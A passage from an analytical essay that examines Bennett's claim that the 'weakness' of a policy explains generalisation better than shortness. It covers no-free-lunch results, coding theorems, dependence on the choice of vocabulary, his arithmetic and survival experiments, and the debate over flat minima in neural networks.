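|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility: the policy allows every required output | 1/15 | 7/15 | 1 |
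| Exact correctness: the policy allows the correct outputs and no others | 1/15 | 1/15 | 1/15 |
| One guess: an output picked at random from those allowed is the right answer | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The first two rows assume that the 15 nonempty sets of outputs are equally likely to be the required or correct set. A policy that allows three outputs includes all the outputs in seven of these sets, but it matches only one set exactly. The third row assumes a single right answer, equally likely to be any of the four outputs. The policy that allows three outputs includes the right answer with probability 3/4, and the agent then picks it with probability 1/3, so the chance of success is 1/4.

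Only the first row favours the weaker policy, and the third row is often more relevant for an agent. An agent at the two buttons presses one of them, and it gains nothing if its policy also permitted the other. This is true even when any one of several outputs would be acceptable. Each output belongs to eight of the 15 sets, so a single choice succeeds with probability 8/15 under all three policies.

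Permissiveness can help when the agent has more than one attempt. Bennett proves this for models that generate several independent candidates and succeed if any of them matches the target. With two candidates, the three policies succeed with probabilities 1/4, 5/12 and 7/16. With one candidate, his theorem gives the same tie as in the third row.

The tie in the second row also depends on how many outputs tend to be correct. Suppose instead that each output is correct with probability 1/4, independently of the others. A policy that allows one output is then exactly correct with probability 0.105, compared with 0.012 for three outputs and 0.004 for four. If each output is correct with probability 3/4, the order reverses, and the probabilities for one, three and four outputs are 0.012, 0.105 and 0.316. Whether a permissive policy generalises therefore depends on the tasks. It will usually be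 wrong in arithmetic, where a sum has one right answer.

### No free lunch

The tie for a single guess is an example of the no-free-lunch theorem. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state it for classification, where an algorithm sees the correct labels for some cases and must guess the rest. If every possible assignment of labels is equally likely, every algorithm has the same expected error on the unseen cases. With m labels, this error is (m − 1)/m, so an algorithm that chooses among four labels is wrong on average for three quarters of the unseen cases.

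This is because the uniform distribution makes each case's label independent of the others. Whatever the algorithm has seen, each label is equally likely for the next case. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. Under the uniform assumption, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

The no-free-lunch theorem appears not to apply to compatibility, because a policy can allow all four labels without penalty, while an algorithm in the theorem has to choose one. The weakest policy therefore does better under compatibility without having learned anything about which label is right.

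A uniform distribution over tasks is itself an assumption, although Bennett defends it on the grounds that anything else would be "an unnecessary assumption". We have seen that the ranking of policies changes depending on whether the distribution is uniform over tasks, sets of correct outputs or single demands.

Lattimore and Hutter object that a uniform distribution over assignments of labels amounts to expecting no pattern in the world, because almost all such assignments have no short description. They propose Solomonoff's prior instead and prove that, under it, some algorithm does better than chance.

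In their proof, the cases are strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1. The algorithm receives the labels of all but k cases. If all of those labels are 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. The assignment "every label is 1" has a short program, so its prior probability stays above some fixed level however large n becomes. With k = 3, only seven other assignments agree with the same observations, and their probabilities shrink towards zero as n grows. For all other observations, the algorithm always predicts the same label, whichever has the lower expected error, and that error is at most one half. For large enough n, its overall expected error is therefore below one half.

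Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". The algorithm sees nearly all the labels, and its advantage over chance may be tiny. They also think that without good training data, even the best algorithm is unlikely to perform well under Solomonoff's prior. Some non-uniform priors don't help either, because they are symmetric enough to make all algorithms perform equally. Exchangeable demands have a similar effect on single guesses, because every unseen output is equally likely to be required.

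The argument shows that a learner must expect some pattern, but it gives less support for preferring short programs. Any prior that kept enough weight on "every label is 1" would also beat chance in this example. The argument concerns classification, where the learner's guesses don't affect which labels it has seen. Lattimore and Hutter note that the problem is more complex when actions affect future observations, as they do for AIXI.

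### Policies that allow everything

A policy that allows everything is compatible with every possible demand, but it predicts nothing and doesn't help an agent choose an action. If weakness measures only compatibility, choosing the weakest policy seems to mean choosing this empty one.

Bennett can reply that his rule considers only correct policies, and that the empty policy is incorrect if the child task counts any output as wrong. This is a good reply for inputs the learner has seen, but the problem remains for new inputs.

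When the vocabulary lists forbidden outputs separately for each context, the weakest correct policy forbids only the outputs known to be wrong in the observed contexts and permits every output everywhere else. Suppose the contexts are the two colours of the lamp, and the learner has seen that only left is correct under red. The weakest correct policy then requires left under red but permits either button under green, so it has memorised the example without generalising from it.

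Bennett calls a model complete if it can produce every valid output, and sound if it can produce only valid ones. A policy that permits every output in new contexts is complete there, but it is sound only if all those outputs are valid. His compatibility theorem favours complete policies whether or not they are sound.

A better reply is that a limited vocabulary cannot express every policy, so a policy that forbids a wrong output in one context may also forbid outputs in others. In the nine-statement lamp language, no correct policy requires left under red while allowing either button under green. The weakest correct policy is {left}, which requires left under both colours.

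Bennett's more practical example is the Apperception Engine, a DeepMind program that finds rules to explain sequences. It uses a language tailored to those sequences and only universal rules, which apply to every object of a given kind. Bennett attributes its success to the weakness of the resulting hypotheses, but adds that the method works only for tasks that the language can describe with such rules. A universal rule also constrains unobserved cases, but it can still be the weakest correct hypothesis if the language cannot limit it to the observed ones. In such a language, the definite predictions come from the vocabulary, and weakness only selects among the policies that the vocabulary can express.

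The problem of permitting everything also arises in real models. The last step of a typical language model gives every token, or unit of text, a probability above zero. If any probability above zero counts as permission, every such model permits every output in every context, so they all tie on weakness. None is exactly correct for a task in which at least one observed output is wrong. Bennett therefore requires researchers to fix a vocabulary and a rule for which outputs count as permitted before they compare models. He acknowledges that changing either changes the measured weakness.

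## Is weakness less dependent on the choice of language than shortness?

Bennett admits that a policy's weakness depends on the vocabulary, but he thinks shortness depends more on the choice of language. *The Wrong Razor* describes simplicity as a product of the "codebook" an agent uses, and weakness as the quantity that no recoding changes.

### A code for any prior

The objection to shortness rests on a small theorem. Any prior that gives positive probability to every hypothesis in a finite set is, to within a factor of two, a shortness prior under some code. That is, if each hypothesis gets the weight 2⁻ˡ, where l is the length of its code word in bits, every weight is within a factor of two of the prior probability.

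Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A code word of ℓ bits has weight 2⁻ˡ, which equals a probability p when ℓ = log₂(1/p), so the three lengths would be 1, 1.74 and 2.32 bits. Code words have whole numbers of bits, so we round up to 1, 2 and 3, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Rounding up adds less than one bit, so each weight is at most the original probability and more than half of it.

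We also need a code with these lengths in which no word is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, such a code exists exactly when the weights add up to at most 1. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses the inequality for the same purpose. The condition always holds here because the probabilities add up to 1 and rounding never raises the weights. In this example the weights add up to 0.875, and the words 0, 10 and 110 form such a code.

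This derivation doesn't depend on the content of the hypotheses. In the two-button example, *Same* took 10 bits and *One* took 15. Someone who finds *One* the most probable can encode it as 0 and *Same* as 110, which makes *One* the shortest hypothesis. Bennett concludes that a preference for short descriptions doesn't identify anything essential to an intelligent agent, because almost any preference has this form in some language.

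### What a freely chosen code leaves out

The theorem is correct, but it covers much less than Solomonoff's prior. A code with three words gives no weight to a fourth hypothesis, so if the fourth is true, no amount of data will lead the learner to it. The prior in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* sums over all programs of a universal machine, so its predictions converge on every computable sequence.

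Universal machines also limit how much a change of language can alter the ranking. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes every length by at most a constant. If the interpreters in both directions take at most 100 bits, two hypotheses whose lengths differ by more than 200 bits on one machine keep their order on the other. A contrived machine can move a few chosen programs up the ranking, but it can't reverse the order of all the programs. A free code can reverse the order of any finite list, and the theorem doesn't count the length of the codebook. On a universal machine, the codebook would be part of the interpreter, so its length would count.

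Some guarantees hold for any code the researcher fixes before seeing the data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* derives a bound on a model's error that fails with probability at most ε. The proof gives each hypothesis h a share εP(h) of the permitted failure probability, where P is a prior based on code length, and the shares add up to at most ε for every code. A badly chosen code makes the bound loose for the best hypothesis, but the bound still fails with probability at most ε.

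Bennett anticipates the reply about invariance. The April 2026 version of *The Wrong Razor* objects that invariance leaves the ranking of interactive policies dependent on the machine, even with a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior supports this objection, but the objection then rests on that prior, and the coding theorem adds little. The coding theorem applies equally to passive prediction, where the simplicity prior has a strong guarantee despite the theorem.

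### Is complexity an illusion?

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett makes a related argument within his own formalism. His first proposition concerns an unrestricted vocabulary, which contains every possible set of states as an item. In the lamp example, this vocabulary includes the program {1}, which is true only when the lamp is red and the agent presses left. The policy {red, left} therefore has a one-item equivalent, as does every other statement, because some single program is true in exactly the same states. Every behaviour then has a description of length one, so length gives no reason to prefer one behaviour to another. *The Wrong Razor* adds that a rule based only on length would then have to choose at random if it treats ties equally.

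The second proposition concerns finite vocabularies, which Bennett considers the realistic case because of the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a bounded region can contain. A finite vocabulary may lack the single program that would replace a longer statement, so statements can differ in length. If the weaker statements happen to be shorter, short policies will generalise well even if their shortness contributes nothing.

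Bennett calls this confounding and compares it to the link between ambulance rides and death. People who leave an accident by ambulance die more often than people who walk away, because severe injury makes both the ride and death more likely. In his analogy, weakness corresponds to the injury and shortness to the ambulance ride.

The proposition proves only that a vocabulary can produce this pattern. Showing that weakness explains the success of short policies in practice would require comparing policies of equal weakness and different length. If the shorter ones still generalised better, weakness could not be the whole explanation. Bennett also treats it as proved that weakness causes efficient learning, but his proofs support this only when success means compatibility and the demands are suitably symmetric.

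Removing an item from a statement always makes it both shorter and weaker, which explains some of the agreement between the two criteria. Shortness and weakness agree perfectly in the nine-statement lamp language, although nobody designed it to make them agree.

### Do evolution and engineering give weak constraints short forms?

Bennett argues that limited resources and natural selection produce the agreement. The number of possible outputs and policies grows exponentially with the size of the vocabulary, so an organism or computer with limited time and space needs a small vocabulary. Natural selection also favours organisms that can adapt to many circumstances, which in his theory are those with weak policies. He concludes that a small vocabulary that can still express weak policies must give them simple forms. He thinks engineers face the same pressures when they design programming languages.

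According to Bennett's thesis, maximising weakness with limited resources leads to simple forms, except in stable environments, where weak constraints can take complex forms. The thesis also holds that maximising simplicity may not lead to weak constraints.

Limited resources plausibly favour compact languages, but a compact language should give its shortest forms to whatever its users need often or quickly, which need not be a weak constraint. "Stop!" is one of the shortest commands in English, and it forbids almost everything. The same problem arises in Bennett's engineering example, which contrasts x86, the instruction set of many computer processors, with NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. He says that x86 has the more general purpose and expresses weaker constraints, but multiplying two matrices takes one short expression in NumPy and a long series of instructions in x86. NumPy's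 designers gave this very specific operation a short form because their users need it often.

The argument also relies on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely, which is a poor description of evolution. An organism's ancestors faced particular tasks again and again, such as finding food and avoiding predators. A vocabulary that evolved under those conditions contains information about them. So if Bennett is right about where our languages come from, preferring short descriptions in them may be quite sensible, as long as new tasks resemble the old ones.

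### Adding distinctions changes the weakest policy

We can apply the same test to weakness by keeping the task fixed and changing the language. Suppose there are five states, and the vocabulary has two programs, A = {1, 2, 3} and B = {3, 4, 5}. The task has one input, the statement {A, B}, and one correct output, also {A, B}. The policies {A} and {B} are both correct, and each has two completions, itself and {A, B}.

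Now we add the programs {4} and {4, 5}. Both can be true together with B, but neither can be true with A. The policy {B} gains three completions, one with each new program and one with both, so it has five, while {A} still has two. If we add {1} and {1, 2} instead, {A} has five and {B} has two. The statement {A, B} is true only in state 3, where none of the new programs is true, so it gains no completions and both policies remain correct in either case.

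Bennett's rule would choose neither policy here, because the empty policy is weaker than both and is also correct, since the task has no wrong outputs. The choice does depend on the count if we add a sixth state and a program C = {6}, and let {C} be a second input with no correct output. The empty policy then fails because it allows {C}. The correct policies are {A}, {B} and {A, B}, and the last always has just one completion.

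| Programs added to A, B and C | Completions of {A} | Completions of {B} | Weakest correct policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | {A} and {B} tie |
| {4} and {4, 5} | 2 | 5 | {B} |
| {1} and {1, 2} | 5 | 2 | {A} |
| All four | 5 | 5 | {A} and {B} tie |

When every part of a description counts as a statement, shortness and weakness can conflict only in tasks where some input has no correct output, which is unusual. In other tasks, adding items to the vocabulary changes neither choice as long as the shortest and weakest policy stays correct, so weakness is no more stable than shortness.

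In the table, shortness is the more stable criterion. {A} and {B} each have one item in all four vocabularies, so they always tie on length. Other changes to the vocabulary, such as adding a single item that abbreviates a two-item policy, affect shortness more directly.

The effect on weakness also has no fixed limit. In a world with more states, we could add k programs that are all true together in some state where B is true, while none of them is ever true when A is. {B} would then have 2ᵏ + 1 completions, or 1,025 for ten added programs, while {A} would still have two. The argument behind the invariance theorem doesn't apply here, because finite vocabularies generally can't express each other's distinctions.

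### Two descriptions of the same fact

Another problem is that two statements that are true in exactly the same states can differ in weakness, even if we allow every program. Suppose there are only two states, 1 and 2. The statement {{1}} contains one program, which is true only in state 1. The statement {{1}, {1, 2}} adds a program that is true in both states, so it is also true only in state 1. The first statement has two completions, itself and the second statement, while the second has only itself, so adding a program that is always true halves the weakness.

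This breaks the proof of the first proposition in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*. Bennett infers that a statement and a single program have the same extension because they are true in the same states. Under his definition, however, different statements never have the same extension. Every statement is one of its own completions, so two statements with the same extension would contain each other and therefore be identical.

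The conclusion fails too. Let the only input be the empty statement and the only correct output be {{1}, {1, 2}}. The policy {{1}, {1, 2}} is correct, but the one-item policies {{1}}, {{2}} and {{1, 2}} all allow wrong outputs. For example, {{1}} allows the output {{1}}. So even with an unrestricted vocabulary, a correct policy may need two items.

Bennett's 2025 thesis repeats the claim that every statement has the same extension as some single program. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, from August 2026, contradicts that claim. In one of its proofs, Bennett uses the correct principle that statements with equal extensions are equal. But he keeps the old definition of an extension, so {{1}} and {{1}, {1, 2}} still have different weaknesses. His vocabulary of forbidden outputs for generative models avoids the problem because each pattern of permitted outputs corresponds to exactly one statement,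 which is not true of vocabularies in general.

The first proposition becomes true if we treat statements as the same behaviour whenever they are true in the same states. Weakness would then need a new definition, because counting sets of items makes it partly a property of form, which is what Bennett objects to in shortness. It could be defined as the number of states in which a policy is true. Then {{1}} and {{1}, {1, 2}} would both score 1, and A and B would both score 3 whatever else the vocabulary contained. Correctness would have to be redefined to match.

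This score would still depend on what counts as one state. If we split state 4 into a dry state and a wet one by recording the weather, B would be true in four states and A in three. Bennett treats states as basic features of the world that need no further description, but anyone applying the theory has to decide how finely to divide them.

### The body as the answer

Bennett's main defence is that the agent's body fixes the vocabulary. His thesis describes a maze robot whose vocabulary consists of sensor signals, such as "wall close" and "path open", and movements, such as "pivot right". The robot can't turn left, so "wall close, pivot left" isn't a statement in its language. Similarly, {4} belongs in the vocabulary only if the agent's body can make that distinction.

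This excludes arbitrary additions once someone has specified the body. But a supporter of shortness can give the same answer, by measuring the length of programs in the instructions of a real computer's processor. This settles which language to use, but it doesn't show that the language is a good one for learning. Two robots could share the programs A, B and C, while one could also detect {4} and {4, 5} and the other {1} and {1, 2}. By Bennett's rule, they would learn different policies from the same examples, and we can't tell from their bodies alone which policy will generalise.

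A body also doesn't determine a single vocabulary. Bennett describes computers as stacks of "abstraction layers", each with its own vocabulary. A Python program runs on an interpreter written in C, which runs on hardware, and one could count completions at any of these levels. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett allows any set of programs to define a layer.

That paper also proposes a way to compare vocabularies. The utility of a vocabulary for a task is the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. Bennett recommends a small vocabulary with high utility. The example with A, B and C has one correct output. Adding {4} and {4, 5} gives a utility of 5 − 1 = 4, and so does adding {1} and {1, 2}. Both vocabularies have five items, so they tie on Bennett's two criteria, but one favours {B} and the other favours {A}.

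Bennett concedes that beyond a certain point, a larger language can raise utility by giving the weakest correct policies more completions, without changing which policies those are. Utility is highest when the vocabulary contains every program, but he thinks this is unattainable in practice because any system we can build has a finite vocabulary.

### Which recodings leave weakness unchanged?

Bennett states in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* that changing the language changes the value of weakness, while *The Wrong Razor* claims that weakness survives every recoding. These claims seem to conflict, but "recoding" can mean two things.

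Bennett proves that changing a model's parameters without changing its output probabilities leaves its weakness the same. Two neural networks with different weights but identical behaviour therefore have the same weakness. He makes the same point in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026) against measures that depend on how a network's parameters represent its behaviour.

Weakness doesn't depend on which program produces a behaviour, which is an advantage over measuring a network by its parameters. Kolmogorov complexity has the same advantage, because it is the length of the shortest program for a behaviour, regardless of which program currently produces it. But Kolmogorov complexity does depend on the reference machine, just as weakness depends on the vocabulary.

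Changing the vocabulary for outputs can change a model's weakness even if the model stays the same. For example, one model might draw cars only in crimson and scarlet, and another only in navy and azure. If the vocabulary distinguishes only red from blue, each model permits one output and has a weakness of 1. If it distinguishes crimson from scarlet but treats all blues alike, the first model permits two outputs and has a weakness of 2² − 1 = 3, while the second still has a weakness of 1. If it instead distinguishes navy from azure but treats all reds alike, the second model is the weaker one.

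### From counting to measuring

For continuous languages, Bennett replaces the number of completions with a measure μ, which assigns a size to sets of them:

w_μ(π) = μ(Ext(π)).

Counting is the special case in which every completion has a weight of 1. With other measures, new distinctions need not increase the total weight. When we added {4} and {4, 5} to the vocabulary of A and B, the count for {B} rose from two to five. We could instead divide the original weight of the statement {B} equally among itself and its three new completions, giving each a quarter. {A, B} would keep its weight of 1, so the policy {B} would still have a total of 2, the same as {A}. But the definitions don't require this division, and someone who thinks the new distinctions matter could give them more weight.

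A measure also makes comparisons possible when there are infinitely many outputs. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides of up to one metre. One policy permits only sides below 0.6 metres and another only sides above 0.6 metres. Counting can't rank them, because each permits infinitely many sizes. Measured by side length, the first policy's range is 0.6 metres wide and the second's is 0.4. Measured by area, the ranges are 0.36 and 0.64 square metres wide, so the order is reversed.

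*The Wrong Razor* claims that weakness with a measure is invariant under reparameterisation, meaning a change in the variables that describe the outputs. If we choose side length as the measure and then describe every tile by its area, the small-tile policy still has a size of 0.6, because we carry the original measure over to the new description. The invariance therefore holds once we have chosen a measure, but it doesn't help us choose between side length and area.

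Choosing a measure amounts to making an assumption about future demands, much as choosing a prior does. If the next customer's tile is equally likely to have any side length up to a metre, the small-tile policy permits it with probability 0.6. If it is equally likely to have any area up to a square metre, the probability is 0.36. Bennett's theorem for measures requires demands to be exchangeable with respect to μ, which roughly means that rearranging the unseen outputs without changing the sizes of sets leaves the probabilities unchanged. *The Wrong Razor* also claims that choosing the weakest policy gives the best worst-case result, but only among exchangeable demand distributions.

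Some comparisons don't depend on these choices. If one policy contains all the items of another and more, it has fewer completions in every vocabulary that can express both. In a finite language, it also has a smaller total under any measure that gives every completion a positive, finite weight. This is essentially Mitchell's ordering of hypotheses from general to specific, and ranking by shortness gives the same order. But when neither policy contains the other, as with {A} and {B}, each is a completion of itself but not of the other. Someone can therefore choose a measure that ranks either one first, much as someone can choose a code that makes any hypothesis the shortest.

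## What have experiments with weakness shown?

We can't tell from theory alone how well weakness works in practice, because someone can pick a vocabulary or a measure that favours almost any policy. Bennett has tested it on binary arithmetic, small artificial worlds and neural networks. The weaker policies usually did better, but the tests differed in how they defined success and in what they compared the weaker policies with.

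### Binary arithmetic

The first test, in Bennett's 2023 paper, used 8-bit strings with four bits of input followed by four bits of output. If we read the input as two 2-bit numbers, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 01 10 0011. There are 16 possible inputs, so addition and multiplication each have 16 correct strings.

In each trial, the program chose one of the eight positions and deleted that bit from every string, and the learner had to fill it in. The learner saw between 4 and 14 of the 16 complete strings, chosen at random. The program then computed the weakest and the shortest policy that fitted those examples, measuring a policy's length by its number of items, and used each policy to complete all 16 strings. A policy succeeded only if it allowed the 16 correct strings and no other completions.

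Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples and published the success rates for three of those numbers, with 95% intervals:

| Task | Examples seen | Weakest policy | Shortest policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.11 ± 0.039 | 0.10 ± 0.037 | 1.1 |
| Addition | 10 | 0.27 ± 0.064 | 0.13 ± 0.048 | 2.1 |
| Addition | 14 | 0.68 ± 0.106 | 0.24 ± 0.097 | 2.8 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 0.05 ± 0.026 | 0.01 ± 0.011 | 5.0 |
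| Multiplication | 10 | 0.16 ± 0.045 | 0.08 ± 0.034 | 2.0 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 0.46 ± 0.061 | 0.21 ± 0.050 | 2.2 |

With six examples of addition, the two rules did about equally well. With 10 or 14 examples, the weakest policy succeeded at least twice as often as the other rule's choice. The largest ratio, 5, is also the least certain. If there were 256 trials, as the published interval suggests, it comes from about 12 successes against 2.

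These ratios correspond to gains of 10% to 400%. The 2023 paper correctly puts the weakest policy's success rate at 110 to 500% of the shortest policy's rate. But in August 2026 Bennett wrote that weakness had "beat MDL by 110-500%" (MDL is minimum description length), which misstates a 10% gain as a 110% gain.

Bennett also recorded the share of the 16 correct strings that each policy allowed, whether or not it also allowed wrong ones. The average for addition with 10 examples was 0.91 for the weakest policy and 0.69 for the shortest. Any policy that fits the examples already allows those 10 strings, which make up 0.625 of the total. The weakest policy therefore allowed, on average, about 76% of the six unseen correct strings, and the shortest about 17%.

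Most of the shortest policy's 17% comes from the trials in which it succeeded. When it failed, it allowed only about 5% of the correct unseen strings, whereas a learner that filled each gap by tossing a coin would allow half. A rule that picked a bit for every gap would be unlikely to pick the wrong one 95% of the time, so these policies probably allowed neither bit in most of the gaps and had, in effect, memorised the examples. The difference between the rules was smaller in multiplication (63% against 41%), where some gaps have two correct fillings because zero times anything is zero.

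The shortest policies memorised the examples, which is surprising because the usual argument for short descriptions is that a rule takes less space than a list of its examples. But length here depends on which logical formulas count as single items. Bennett says the possible statements were all the formulas about the eight bits in propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". He lists the program's tools, including the search algorithm A*, and leaves the details to a technical appendix. If the vocabulary had a short item for "one of these ten strings" and none for "the sum of the inputs", a policy that memorised the examples could be short.

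The vocabulary must have affected the weakest policy too. If every formula had been available as a policy, the weakest one would have forbidden only the wrong bit in each string the learner had seen and allowed either bit everywhere else. It would have allowed all 16 correct strings but never recovered the full task exactly. Bennett's weakest policies did recover the task in some trials, and left out correct strings in others, so either the vocabulary or the search excluded that policy. As with the Apperception Engine, the definite predictions didn't come from weakness.

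The experiment also covers only 16 tasks, one for each combination of two operations and eight positions for the missing bit. One task is trivial because the largest sum of two 2-bit numbers is 6, or 0110, so the first output bit in addition is always 0. The intervals in the table reflect the random choice of examples and don't measure how the rules would compare on other kinds of task.

The results of this test are evidence that weakness can beat shortness on regular tasks in at least one vocabulary. They don't confirm Bennett's theorem, because the test measured exact correctness and the theorem supports weakness only for compatibility. They also don't conflict with the tie between the two rules when all tasks are equally likely, because addition and multiplication are far more regular than a typical task drawn at random.

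### Surviving new demands

Bennett (2026) applied weakness to survival in *Why Does Life Exist?* He built artificial worlds with 48 possible outcomes, each a list of ten yes-or-no features. A policy is a set of commitments to particular feature values, two of which are compulsory. The system has already encountered four outcomes that agree with the compulsory commitments. It then faces a random subset of the other 44 outcomes as new requirements, with every subset equally likely, and survives only if its policy permits every outcome in that subset.

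A policy can overcommit and still fit the four observed outcomes. For example, if all four have the value "yes" for some other feature, a policy that requires "yes" still fits. When features are set by fair coin tosses, each of the eight remaining features has a one-in-eight chance of having the same value in all four outcomes, so there is one such accidental agreement per trial on average. Requiring that value would rule out about half of the unseen outcomes that the policy would otherwise permit.

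In 4,000 trials across 200 worlds, the weakest fitting policy's log survival probability was on average 1.674 bits higher than that of a randomly chosen fitting policy. Each additional outcome a policy permits doubles its chance of survival, so the weakest policy permitted about 1.7 more outcomes on average, and its typical chance of survival was about 3.2 times as high. Both chances were still far below one in a billion, because a random subset of 44 outcomes contains 22 of them on average, and a policy fails if the subset includes even one outcome it forbids.

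Bennett acknowledges that these worlds illustrate the size of the effect but don't independently prove the theorem. Under his assumptions, survival depends only on how many unseen outcomes a policy permits, and the weakness rule maximises that number. The baseline was random choice. The shortest policy would have done just as well, because every fitting policy contains the two compulsory commitments, and the policy with only those two is both the shortest and the weakest.

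The same paper includes a simulation in which having fewer parts helps. Each essential part of a system breaks with probability 0.02 per step. Without repair, a system with three parts gets through a step with probability 0.94, and one with twelve parts with probability 0.78. If the larger system can repair one broken part per step, its chance rises to 0.98. Bennett contrasts the protection against damage that comes from having few parts with the protection against unexpected demands that comes from weakness. Neither simulation tests whether short descriptions help a learner.

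### Weakness and flat minima

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, Bennett moves to neural networks and a popular explanation of why they generalise. A network's weights are the numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures the network's error on the training data. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights, a minimum is the bottom of a valley. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot.

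Many studies have found that networks at flat minima do better on new data. According to *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), a common measure of flatness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction, so a smaller value means a flatter minimum. Flatness is also linked to short descriptions, because weights that need not be precise take fewer digits to write down. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the argument to work in the 1990s that relied on minimum description length.

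The explanation has a serious problem. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that networks built from rectifier units have equivalent networks at arbitrarily sharper minima. A rectifier unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged, so we can multiply its incoming weight by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten without changing the network's output.

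For example, suppose a network computes b × max(0, ax), where a and b are its weights. It gives the same output for every x with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. Suppose also that the only training example has x = 1 and a correct output of 1, and that the loss is the squared error (ab − 1)². Both versions then have zero loss. Adding 0.1 to b changes the first version's output to 1.1 and its loss to 0.01, but changes the second version's output to 2 and its loss to 1. At these minima the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the first version and about 200 for the second, although the two versions behave identically.

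Bennett concludes that flatness cannot cause good generalisation and that the cause is weakness, which rescaling does not change. He defines a network's weakness as the volume of completions compatible with the function it has learned, so any measured correlation depends on the chosen vocabulary and the rule for which outputs are permitted.

*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* compares 100 networks with the same architecture and training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, generalisation had a correlation of 0.374 with weakness and −0.226 with sharpness, while simplicity did not predict generalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the correlation with weakness was 0.384, and simplicity was also somewhat predictive.

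The correlation of 0.374 between weakness and generalisation is moderate, corresponding to about 14% of the variation, and is very unlikely to be chance. The correlation of −0.226 for sharpness implies that sharper networks generalised worse, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. With 100 networks, a rough 95% range for the strength of the correlation is 0.19 to 0.53 for weakness and 0.03 to 0.40 for sharpness. Weakness may be the better predictor, but the ranges overlap too much for this sample to show it clearly.

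The comparison also does not establish that weakness affects accuracy, because something else about the networks could affect both, as in Bennett's example of the ambulance. A stronger test would change a network's weakness while holding the other plausible causes fixed, and check whether its accuracy on new data changed.

Bennett's other argument against flatness is about batch size, the number of examples a network processes between updates to its weights. Earlier research connected smaller batches with flatter minima and better generalisation. Bennett instead reports that large batches had an advantage on MNIST, which shrank from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. He argues that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is "not a cause but a confounder".

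This doesn't follow, because a real cause can have less effect as data accumulate, just as a passive predictor's prior does. Networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also make few mistakes, so one method can't do much better than another.

### Is flatness irrelevant?

The rescaling example proves that sharpness alone doesn't determine how a network generalises. Sharpness may still be informative for the minima that training finds, since training may seldom reach the rescaled versions that someone can construct by hand. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, accepts that naive measures of sharpness depend on how one writes the weights, but finds that a closer look at training supports the link between flatness and good generalisation, partly because randomness in training pushes networks out of sharp minima more readily than out of flat ones.

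Some experiments also suggest that flatness is informative in practice. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers added wrongly labelled examples to the training data. Networks trained on this data ended up in minima with a much smaller volume than those reached by networks trained on the original data. In *A Function Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) propose that sharpness depends on the function a network learns. If so, sharpness may partly reflect the network's behaviour, even though rescaling can change how sharp a minimum is.

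Other researchers have responded to the rescaling problem by redefining flatness. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, modified existing measures so that they stay the same when the weights change but the function doesn't. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes another measure in direct answer to Dinh's objection, and bounds the difference between a network's error on its training data and on new data. The constant in that bound grows with the square of the dimension, so the bound may be too loose to help with large networks. Still, these measures make a fairer comparison with weakness than ordinary sharpness does, because Bennett's main objection doesn't apply to them.

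*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) independently supports Bennett's claim that flatness doesn't explain generalisation. It studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to generalise. Flatness can accompany this change, but the study also isolates flat networks that still only memorise. It concludes that flatness doesn't cause the transition, though the degree of flatness is related to how quickly generalisation happens. These results don't show that weakness is the right explanation.

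### Training on the closest of several attempts

In August 2026, Bennett applied weakness to generative models using Explorative Modeling, a training method that Gladstone, Ji and Du had developed. The model produces K outputs for each training example, and training updates it using only the one closest to the example. With K = 1, a model can reduce its average error by producing one safe answer, but with a larger K it can do better by varying its answers, because only the closest one counts.

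Bennett's first experiment tested whether a larger K leads to a weaker policy. A small network received an input and some random numbers and produced one of twelve outputs, each a point in space. Bennett trained it with six values of K from 1 to 32 and with two kinds of data. In one kind, all twelve outputs were equally common for every input, while in the other their frequencies depended on the input. Bennett ran each combination twelve times, for 144 runs in total.

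To measure weakness, he drew 240 outputs from the trained network for each of 4,096 inputs. An output counted as permitted if at least one draw landed within 0.64 of its point. Which outputs count depends on the number of draws. An output that the network produces once in 240 attempts on average has a 63% chance of counting as permitted.

When the outputs were equally common, the network permitted all twelve by K = 16, so its measured weakness could not rise further. When output frequencies depended on the input, weakness was higher at every value of K from 2 upwards than at K = 1. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this kind of training makes policies more permissive, at least in a small network.

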